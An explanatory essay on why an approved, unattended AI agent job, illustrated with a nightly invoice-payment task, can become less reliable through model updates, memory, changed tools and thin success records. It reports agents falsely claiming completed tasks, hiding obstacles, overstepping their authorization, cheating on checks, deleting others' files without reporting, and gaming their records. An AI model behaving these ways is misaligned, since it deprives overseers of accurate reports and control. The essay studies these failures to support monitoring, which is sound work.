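An upgrade can also be an improvement for a user who watches the agent work but not for the owner of an unattended job. For example, a new model might take fewer improper actions but more often fail to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user at the screen may notice the missing file, but the owner of a nightly job has little to go on besides the agent's report.

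### Why a better model can make an unattended job worse

A model's average score can rise even when it gets worse at some cases, and a recurring job may depend on those cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3 percent of the questions got reliably better and 8.3 percent got reliably worse. When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels at random, almost no questions met their standard, so chance cannot explain the changes.

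These were single questions without tools, but the pattern also appears in agents. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes a web agent that attempted the same 150 tasks after each round of training. In the first stage, the agent did better on 23 to 28 tasks after each update and worse on 19 to 21.

Suppose the company has 30 regular suppliers that send equal numbers of invoices. The old model misreads 5 percent of each supplier's invoices. The new one reads every invoice from 29 suppliers correctly and misreads every invoice from the thirtieth. Its overall error rate is lower, at 3.3 percent, but one supplier's payments are now wrong every month in the same way. A user in a chat could correct the first mistake, but an unattended job repeats it until somebody notices.

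Other software may also depend on the exact form of the old model's output. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading those answers would hardly notice a decline, but an accounting system that expects dates in one format might reject dates in another or process them incorrectly.

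Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict "negative flips", answers that were right before a model update and wrong after it. They compared older and newer versions of small open models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how much the two versions disagreed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No single signal worked across all the tasks. The signals also require access to a model's internal numbers, which commercial vendors generally do not provide.

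Vendors test for such problems on a larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. Automatic checks then looked for unwanted behavior. OpenAI says the method can predict very large increases in such behavior, but acknowledges that user traffic keeps changing and that the original working conditions are hard to recreate. A vendor could run this test well and still miss a problem with one supplier's invoices. The owner could use the same method on her old invoices, since she knows the right answers.

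### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Sometimes the model's name stays the same and the agent still behaves differently. In spring 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed the change on April 7.
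- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Wider testing later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

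Programs that called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. An owner who sets up a job in a product like this is therefore approving the vendor's instructions for the agent, which apply alongside her own, as well as the model.

She would probably not have noticed these changes. A dialog in the product explained the lower reasoning effort, but nobody would see it during an unattended run. Anthropic says the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A nightly job that starts a fresh session each time would probably have avoided the reasoning bug, but not the shorter responses.

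A provider can change a model's weights, its numerical precision or the hardware it runs on while the endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests, still responds quickly and without errors. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends the same prompts at intervals and compares the spread of answers over time. The monitor detected such changes in controlled tests. When it followed one model at several providers, stability differed considerably between providers and within a single provider. Xu and Wu note that early research on OpenAI's GPT models had already found behavior shifting between dated versions.

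### Pinned and automatically updated models

An owner can pin a job to an exact model version or let it follow the vendor's default. Pinning prevents an overnight switch from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the surrounding product can still change, and the pin works only until the vendor retires the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), written by a team whose product supports contact-center staff in about 5.3 million chats a month, puts the cycle of forced replacements at roughly 12 months.

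Many developers replace a retired model only after the vendor shuts it down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched open-source projects for code changes that replaced a retired model and compared their dates with the vendors' announcements. An estimated 82 percent came after the shutdown, and the median change came 39 days late. Reviewers classed only 40 percent of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working product, so not all of these projects had broken in the meantime. Longer notice helped. With about two to four months' notice, 89 percent of replacements for Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13 percent for an OpenAI service that had a full year.

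When a model is retired, a job that depends on it can fail without visible signs. In about 8 percent of genuine replacements, the software had returned normal-looking output despite the failure. One program for identifying animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Few developers seem to have tested the successor. Only 4.5 percent of the messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Open-source projects include many hobby programs, so a finance department might do better.

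Pinning suits the invoice job better than automatic updates because a wrong payment does more harm than a few months with an older model. Its main benefit is that the owner can compare the two models before the switch. If she changes the model name on the last day without running any old invoices, she gets the same untested model as with an automatic update, only later. Automatic updates make more sense where mistakes do little harm, or where a new model fixes a danger as serious as the one OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6 Sol.

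### Memory that makes an agent more willing to act

An agent with memory can change while its model stays the same. After a run, it saves a summary of what it did and how that turned out. Before the next run, the software picks the entries that look relevant and adds them to the text the model reads. These entries work much like extra instructions that the owner didn't write.

Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from ordinary web and household tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models they tested became more likely to comply. On a browser test, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful requests without memory and 51 percent with it. Replacing the memory with unrelated instructions of the same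 length lowered the figure to 38 percent, so the increase came from the memory's content rather than its length.

The saved entries mostly described how to finish a task and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. The effect appeared early and persisted even in trials of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of past refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

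Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and summarized the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent beforehand to 54.4 percent afterwards.

In their second experiment, which is closer to office work, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave the agent a new case. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good feedback before over the one that served the customer or the company. In one example, an agent whose refunds had pleased customers offers a refund that nobody asked for. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure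 shows that models are susceptible to such a memory but not how often a working agent would build one up.

The invoice job will seldom receive an openly harmful request, but leaving an invoice for staff is something like a refusal. If the agent remembered which invoices led to released payments, its memory would hold many examples of preparing a payment and few of leaving an invoice for staff. The agent might then start to accept weaker matches. Neither experiment tested this, but both results suggest it.

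Revised instructions can also help a great deal. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) compares 261 medical task outcomes before and after the agents' reusable skills were automatically revised. The revision corrected 117 wrong results and made five right ones wrong. Freezing an agent's memory and skills would give up gains like these. But someone had to run the same tasks with the old and revised skills to find the five that got worse, which a nightly job doesn't do.

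Memory also complicates a change of model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that the new model has to use notes written by the old one. The agent starts normally and the memory still returns results, so no error appears if the new model uses the notes badly. Testing the new model with an empty memory would miss this problem.

### Tools that change under the same name

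The model reads a tool's description, which includes the list of inputs the tool accepts. The tool runs code that often calls a service on another company's computers. The description, the code or the service can change while the tool's name stays the same.

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared successive versions of tools in 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, which make tools available to agents. They found 580 backward-compatible changes to the inputs that tools accept, meaning that every old request still worked. Of these, 412 also allowed requests that the old version would have rejected. Many were minor, but at least 76 added or widened an input that controls what an action affects, where data goes or how a command runs. For instance, a tool that ran commands on the user's computer began to let the agent choose the command interpreter. Most of the serious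 changes came from a few packages, so the counts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or check such connections. They could determine the behavior of six, and none of those asked for approval again when a tool began to accept more. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, kept existing approvals because it identifies a tool by name.

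Tools can also change while their descriptions stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with every version number fixed. Seven tools began to give different responses. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a request can remain valid while different code carries it out, for example after a lost connection or a gradual software rollout. The new code may send the result to a different place or change different records.

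For closed tools, the fingerprint that Zhou proposes covers only the published description. If a tool's source code is public, the fingerprint covers the code itself, so a rewrite changes it even if the name and version stay the same. Chen and colleagues instead record a tool's responses while they trust it and repeat some of the requests later. Each method misses something:

| Change | Fingerprint of name, version and interface | Fingerprint of source code | Repeated test requests |
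|---|---|---|---|
| The tool accepts a new input | Detects it | Detects it | May miss it, because old requests still work |
| Someone rewrites the code under the same version number | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it if a request reaches the difference |
| The outside service behind the tool changes | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if a request reaches the difference |
| The tool sends data elsewhere but returns the same answers | Misses it | Detects it if the new code is part of the fingerprint | Miss it |

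Test requests also cause a problem with tools that write data. An owner can safely run a purchase-order lookup on a closed order every night, but testing the payment tool would create a draft payment unless the accounting system has a separate test environment.

### Experienced agents and changed tools

Memory from an earlier run can lead an agent to misuse a tool that has since changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the participants field was named "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other. The services accepted requests in the old form without an error but ignored the unrecognized field, so the agent created a meeting with no participants.

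In one set of tests, the documentation gave the permitted range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience of the tool had to guess, and 63 percent succeeded. Valid experience raised that to 100 percent, and outdated experience lowered it to 23 percent.

Better documentation helped the newcomers much more than the experienced agents. When it contained the full answer, newcomers succeeded in at least 88 percent of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 percent. The experienced agents often failed because they didn't check the documentation, which at most 6 percent of them searched before their first change to the data. Some had a definition that listed "guests" and still wrote "attendees". In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had finished the task.

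The experiment used six models, simple services and changes that the researchers chose, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. But the conditions that led to the failure are ordinary. Xu and colleagues cite a separate test of real services in which four of five endpoints silently ignored an unrecognized input. The failure also appeared with every kind of memory the researchers tried, and it increased with the number of earlier tasks. A recurring job builds up this kind of experience, and a long series of successful runs may make the agent less likely to check.

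Xu and colleagues found that telling agents the tool had changed barely helped. Having agents read back the stored result after each change worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. Another fix needed fewer calls. When the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step, and most of the damage disappeared. An owner could therefore ask for such a check from the first run onward, so that it stays in the agent's memory.

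### Websites, documents and the agent's own earlier work

An agent that uses a website depends on its layout, much as other agents depend on their tools. Xu and colleagues summarize an experiment called SKILL.nb, in which agents with saved workflows repeated the same web tasks after the interface changed, and the agents' success rate fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. In MCPEvol-Bench, which altered 123 real tool servers, success also fell, but agents with added memory, planning or self-checking lost less. Memory can therefore help an agent adapt as well as mislead it, perhaps depending on whether the agent saves general methods or exact steps.

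An agent can also change the files that its later runs depend on. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes coding agents that received a series of requests for the same software, each in a new conversation. The most common reason for an agent's first failure was that it had broken something that already worked. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases where an existing test failed, the test came from an earlier request in the same series, so the agent had broken its own earlier work. A nightly job that keeps adding to the same spreadsheet or report faces a similar risk, because each run relies on files shaped by earlier runs, without the conversations that explained them.

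None of these experiments changes the incoming documents, which would be what changes most often in the invoice job. A supplier may buy new billing software, merge with another company or start listing freight separately. The owner might see such a change only if the agent stopped because of it. An invoice for "1.140,00" means 1,140 in much of Europe, but software that expects American notation might read it as 1.14. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order should catch that mistake, because the order shows a very different amount. The comparison offers less protection when both readings are believable, as with a due date of 03/04, which could be March 4 or April 3.

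### Overstepping within a single run

An agent can also exceed its authority when nothing has changed since the approval. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tests this. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and a contact record has all the necessary details. The agent still searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft, although nobody has attacked it or told it to look there.

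Each of the test's 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route but also offers a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Six of the 13 models completed at least 90 percent of the tasks, and those six overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. The less capable models overstepped less, partly because they got less done. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since at least one model finished without it on 86 percent of the tasks analyzed.

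These rates don't describe ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight preliminary attempts had taken an unauthorized shortcut. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent of them. Still, the test establishes that capable models often take access they don't need when it is available.

Cao and colleagues call this behavior "drift", but their test covers single sessions and does not measure the change between runs that makes an approval stale. The behavior was quite stable. For the three models that overstepped most, a task that produced it once produced it in about 83 to 86 percent of repeated attempts. An invoice agent with this habit might read unrelated mail on the night of the trial and on every night after it. Requiring fresh approval after each change would not prevent this, because the agent would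 be behaving as it did in the trial. The owner would have to restrict the agent's access at the start, or check what it reads as well as what it produces.

### What the colleague would find in the morning

Each of these changes would reach the invoice job differently, and the colleague who releases the payments would see only some of them.

A new model with the habits that Toloka found in GPT-5.6 might prepare the same $1,140 payment to the printer twice. Both drafts would be below the $2,000 ceiling, and each would match a real purchase order. A careful colleague might spot two identical lines side by side, but would be less likely to spot them on consecutive nights. A model that failed to mention obstacles would be harder to catch. If the order lookup failed for three invoices and the agent left them in the mailbox without comment, the only sign in the list of drafts would be that it was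 shorter. The owner could catch this by checking that the number of invoices received each night equals the number of drafts plus the number of invoices the agent reports leaving for staff.

Memory would probably change the job more slowly. Suppose staff approve two invoices from a supplier that exceed their orders by the cost of freight, and the agent saves this as a rule for that supplier. It might later mistake a price increase for freight and accept it. The drafts would show a familiar supplier and believable amounts, so the colleague would have little reason to open the order. The owner could find the problem by reading the saved notes, or by running old invoices with memory on and off.

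A changed tool could affect every draft at once. If the accounting system renamed the payment date field and ignored the old name, the agent could keep using the old name and report success each night. The colleague would notice blank dates, but not dates the system had filled in by default. The first sign of a problem might be suppliers complaining about late payments. If the purchase-order lookup changed and began returning the wrong orders, the drafts could look perfect because the agent would correctly match invoices to the orders it was given.

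Staff would often notice when a supplier changed its invoice format. If the agent could not find a match, it would leave the invoice for them, and a sudden pile from one supplier would be easy to see. But they could not tell from the drafts whether the agent had read more than it needed. It could look through every supplier's bank details to process one invoice and still produce a correct payment, and only a log of its tool calls would show what else it had opened.

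## What a record of successful runs can justify

After some months without apparent problems, the owner and her colleague will probably trust the invoice job more than they did after the trial. They may want to extend the approval for another year or let the agent do more. If the colleague starts rejecting drafts, they may want to withdraw the approval instead. In each case, they would be using past results as evidence about future runs. A clean record is a series of runs in which nobody found a failure, and simple probability limits what it can justify. In the arithmetic below, a run fails if the agent handles at least one invoice wrongly that night.

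### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same unknown probability of failing, p, and one run's outcome has no effect on another's. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so such a record counts against high values of p. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

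(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a year of 250 clean runs, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent per run. After the trial alone, when n was 1, the exact equation gives a bound of 95 percent, so as a test of whole runs, the trial ruled out only failure rates above 95 percent.

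Even the bound after a full year is weaker than it sounds. If the job did fail 1.2 percent of the time, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in another year. The bound is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, not a best guess. A best guess also depends on how likely each failure rate seemed before the first run. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would, after 250 clean runs, put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 252, but would give only even odds of a second clean year.

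Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 12 years of weeknights. Companies have to replace their models roughly every 12 months, so a nightly job will rarely collect more than 250 runs on any one model. The owner can't make up the shortfall by counting each invoice as a run. At 18 invoices a night, a clean year contains 4,500 correct decisions, but they aren't independent, so she can't use 3/4,500 (less than 0.1 percent) as the bound.

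### Similar invoices

Invoices from one supplier usually come from the same billing software and look alike. If the agent reads one correctly, it will probably read the next correctly too, so the hundredth correct reading adds little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, the agent reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. A clean year with 30 suppliers then provides only 30 pieces of evidence about layouts, and the upper bound on the share of layouts the agent misreads is about 10 percent. Although the record is excellent evidence about those 30 suppliers, it is poor evidence about a new one.

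The same problem affects software that makes decisions in quick succession. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyze a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. They assume that its decisions are independent, but note that successive decisions may be linked and that the assumption is approximate at best. They recommend checking how much a reliability claim depends on the independence assumption.

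For the invoice job, the owner could make that check by counting the clean year as 4,500 invoices, 250 nights, 30 suppliers or perhaps 12 month-ends, when unusual invoices tend to arrive. Which count matters depends on what could go wrong. For a fault that appears only at month-end, 12 clean examples give an upper bound of about 22 percent on the failure rate.

### Failures missing from the count

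A clean record also depends on somebody noticing failures. If people notice only a fraction d of them, the record bounds the rate of noticed failures at 3/n, but the true failure rate only at 3/(n × d). If the colleague would catch one failed run in four, 250 apparently clean runs bound the true rate at 4.8 percent. If she cannot see a certain kind of failure, such as the agent reading mail it had no reason to open, d is zero for that kind and the record sets no bound on its rate.

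Software that labels runs automatically can make d very small. Anthropic warns that the outcome shown for a scheduled Claude task describes "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work." Archiving can also affect the label. If the owner archives the session of a successful run, its label changes to "Cancelled", and a session archived before the run has started counts as "Failed". A count of these labels would therefore reflect archiving as well as the agent's work. Anthropic tells users to open the run and read its transcript.

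Even an accurate count of failures can mislead if it doesn't separate them by type. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the braking monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor who knew only that there were four failures couldn't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

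The invoice job has the same two kinds of error, and the owner should count them separately. An invoice that the agent needlessly leaves for staff takes somebody a few minutes, while a wrong payment can cost up to $2,000. She should also be careful about what she counts as a success. A safe journey after the car brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, a payment that nobody disputes may still be wrong, because a supplier that was paid twice has little reason to call.

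### Giving agents the same task repeatedly

Researchers can avoid some of these problems in a laboratory, where they know the right answer and can repeat a task exactly. They measure pass@k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds every time. To calculate pass^k for a task with c successes in n attempts, they divide the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming tasks for a business accounting system, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k, on the grounds that eventual success after retries does not reflect how people are expected to use the agents. The same reasoning applies to the invoice job, since nobody retries it at nine in the evening.

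An AI agent's success rate can drop sharply when it must succeed on every attempt at a task rather than just one. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o in 2024 succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at simulated retail service tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25 percent of the tasks. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a small model's success rate fell from 81.6 percent on one attempt to 56.1 percent when all four attempts had to succeed.

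These figures also show how failures were spread across tasks. If the LOGIGEN model had the same independent 81.6 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded four times out of four on 44 percent of tasks. If it had always failed the same tasks, that figure would have stayed at 81.6 percent. The actual result lies in between, so some tasks were reliably hard and others came out differently from one attempt to the next. An owner should expect both kinds of failure, since the agent may misread one supplier every month and may also get an invoice wrong tonight that it would have read correctly yesterday.

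In the broadest study of this kind, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline service tasks, five times each. They score consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

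Consistency was low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of approaching a task. The newest models did break fewer rules and judge their own chances of success better. The most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to what the owner of the invoice job fears most. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, provide limited evidence.

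Newer models are similarly uneven. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gives agents analytical tasks in which they must decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of them. On each "stop" task, GPT-6 Astra was right either all three times or never. Such consistency helps an owner because a trial then predicts later runs, but an agent can also be consistently wrong on a task.

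None of these tests reproduces a recurring job, which receives new documents each night. But they suggest that one success on an invoice is weak evidence that the job would handle even that same invoice correctly again. If the owner had rerun her 18 trial invoices four more times on the first evening, she would have learned which decisions stayed the same from run to run.

### What a record is worth after the model changes

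Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether a system's good past performance, which they call "proven in use" evidence, still counts after somebody changes the system. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after a software update, a self-driving car's past miles may no longer indicate how safe it is. Under the IEC 61508 rule, the invoice job's past runs would stop counting on the night a new model replaced the old one.

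Salako and colleagues consider this too severe. Small changes rarely ruin a reliable system, so the old record remains relevant to some degree, though it is hard to say how much. Nobody can simply add the new runs to the old ones, because a changed system no longer produces the same kind of data.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for assessing a new system that engineers think is better than the one it replaces. The assessor states how sure she is that the old system's failure rate was below some figure, and how sure she is that the new system is no worse. Many different opinions about the new system would fit those two statements, so the method calculates the chance of failure from the most pessimistic one.

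If an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system failed less than once in 1,000 uses and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, then before any tests of the new system, her worst-case chance of failure on its next use is 11 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 percent chance that the new system is worse, because the worst case assumes that it would then always fail. Strigini (2025) makes the same point about airliners in a workshop talk. If 90 percent of new models have an accident at most once in ten million flights but 10 percent have one every hundred flights, a passenger on a new model faces about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is a bad one.

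Clean tests quickly rule out the worst possibilities, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, ten clean tests reduce the worst case from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent, and 1,000 bring it down to just over 0.1 percent.

The same formula applies to the invoice job. Suppose the owner has 250 clean runs on the old model and takes the rule of three at face value, so she is 95 percent sure that the old failure rate was below 1.2 percent. Salako and colleagues advise basing confidence in an improvement on how similar changes have turned out. In Toloka's comparison of office agents, 11 of 13 upgrades within a model family raised the average score, which suggests about 85 percent confidence. The other column shows an owner who is almost certain that the new model is an improvement.

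| Clean runs on the new model | Worst-case chance that the next run fails, if she is 85 percent sure the new model is no worse | The same, if she is 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

After twenty clean runs, the owner regains most of the confidence lost when the model changed. Waiting for those runs would take four weeks, but she could save the invoices and purchase orders from 20 past evenings and run the new model on them in an afternoon, with the payment tool switched off. By then the initial opinion of the new model hardly matters, so she has little reason to argue about it before testing. But the worst case never falls below 1.2 percent, because under these beliefs the new model might be exactly as bad as the old one could have been. Lowering that figure would require a stronger reason to trust the old model,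 or a separate argument about the new one.

An owner can't safely skip this calculation by assuming that the new model is at least as good as the old one and carrying over her old opinion. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. If the assessor applies those odds to the new system, ten clean tests all but exclude the bad version, and the expected failure rate drops to 0.05 percent. But suppose the improvement turned the bad version into one that fails one time in ten. Such a system passes ten tests fairly often, so after the same ten clean tests, the expected failure rate is 2.6 percent. The improvement removed the obvious failures, which testing would have caught anyway, and left ones that are harder to find.

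In the examples from Salako and colleagues, a longer record on the old system at first reduces the number of tests that the new version needs, but then increases it without limit. Their assumptions allow for an excellent old system with a poor replacement, and the better the old system looks, the more weight that possibility carries in the worst case.

Old invoices are a limited test because they contain no new suppliers or formats. If the owner wrote her instructions with those invoices in mind, any model that follows the instructions will also do better on them than it would on unfamiliar ones. Random variation makes it harder still to compare the old model with the new one. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a small GPT-5 model attempted the same 278 computer tasks twice and succeeded on 52.5 percent both times, yet 17.3 percent of the tasks had a different result the second time, with as many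 getting worse as getting better. An owner who ran each model once might therefore blame the upgrade for differences that would have appeared anyway. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this by repeating each task under both conditions and testing statistically whether results on that task have changed. For the invoice job, five attempts per model at each of the 18 trial invoices would produce 180 decisions to check, and software could compare most of them with the known answers.

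### Two failures in 20 runs

Bad results can end an approval as well as good ones extend it. A finance department might decide to suspend the invoice job and ask the owner for re-approval whenever two runs out of 20 fail. Suppose the job normally fails 1 percent of the time. The chance of two or more failures in a given window of 20 runs is then

1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 1.7 percent

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no failures and of exactly one. If something changes and the failure rate rises to 5 percent, the same calculation gives 26 percent. The trigger is quiet when nothing is wrong, but a job that has become five times worse still passes about three windows in four.

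How soon the rule triggers a suspension depends on how often the department checks the record. It could check each block of 20 runs when the block ends, or check the latest 20 after every run. It could also keep a running score, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM. A failure is five times as likely at a 5 percent failure rate as at 1 percent, while a clean run is only slightly less likely, so it takes about 39 clean runs to offset one failure. The department would therefore add 39 points for each failure, subtract one for each clean run without going below zero, and suspend the job when the score reaches a chosen total.

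| Rule for suspending the job | Average runs before it fires at a 5 percent failure rate | Average runs before a false alarm at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 20 | 100 |
| Two failures in a separate block of 20 | 76 | 1,186 |
| Two failures in any 20 consecutive runs | 52 | 675 |
| Running score reaches 62 | 52 | 680 |

The running score does no better here than a simple paper tally, because failures are so rare that both methods usually raise an alarm on the second or third one. The number of failures the department will accept before requiring fresh approval matters more than the choice of method. Suspending the job after any failure would catch the change in about four weeks, but would cause two or three false alarms a year. Waiting for two failures in 20 consecutive runs reduces false alarms to one in nearly three years, but lets the faulty job continue for about ten weeks.

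All four averages are correct only if somebody notices every failure. If the colleague notices half of them, a 5 percent failure rate looks like 2.5 percent, and the rule of two in 20 consecutive runs takes about 145 runs to trigger instead of 52. Better checking would often speed up the alarm more than a better formula would.

When the date of a change is known, as with a model upgrade, a sequential probability ratio test fits better. It compares two possible failure rates from a fixed starting point and stops as soon as the evidence clearly favors one. With rates of 1 and 5 percent and roughly a 5 percent chance of error either way, it would suspend the job after two failures in the first eight runs or three in the first 48, and clear the new model after 72 clean runs. It would work poorly over a longer period, because a year of clean runs would offset new failures and delay a suspension.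 The running score avoids this problem because it never falls below zero.

Counting mistakes makes sense when they are small, such as a wrong due date, but a payment to the wrong bank account should suspend the job the first time. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

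### Autonomy earned by performance

Good results could perhaps justify letting a job do more, just as bad results can justify restricting it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose this for new types of system such as self-driving cars. The operator starts on a small scale, where the risk of an accident is acceptable even if the system turns out to be poor, and expands as safe operation accumulates. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise allows operators to relax restrictions as monitored use increases their confidence. For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a restricted pilot into real use.

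A job's own record is evidence of how that job performs with its particular suppliers and tools, which no public benchmark can provide. Starting small limits what the company can lose while it learns. People can also shift their time from work that has gone well for a year to work that has not.

But the record grows slowly compared with the freedom people may want to give the agent. Suppose the company let the agent release payments by itself, up to a total of $500 a night. With a bound of 1.2 percent per run, the expected loss would be at most $6 a night. To raise the limit to $5,000 at the same expected loss, the company would need a bound of 0.12 percent, which takes ten times as many clean runs, or 2,500 over ten years.

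The record also provides no evidence about things the job has never done. The accounting system rejects drafts above $2,000, so a clean year includes none of them. It also includes no payments released by the agent, because the colleague released them all. The company could test the agent's judgment about releases without letting it release any payments. For some months, the agent could mark the drafts it would have released, while the colleague went on deciding without seeing the marks. Each marked draft that she rejected would count as a failure of the proposed arrangement.

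A more basic objection is that the agent helps produce the evidence for its own promotion. It decides which invoices to attempt, writes the summary that people read, and may find ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. An agent could keep a perfect record by preparing only the easiest payments and leaving the rest to staff. The owner would see this only if she tracked the share of invoices left to staff as well as the number of errors.

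Some models do cheat on checks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, and a history of runs could easily list that as a success.

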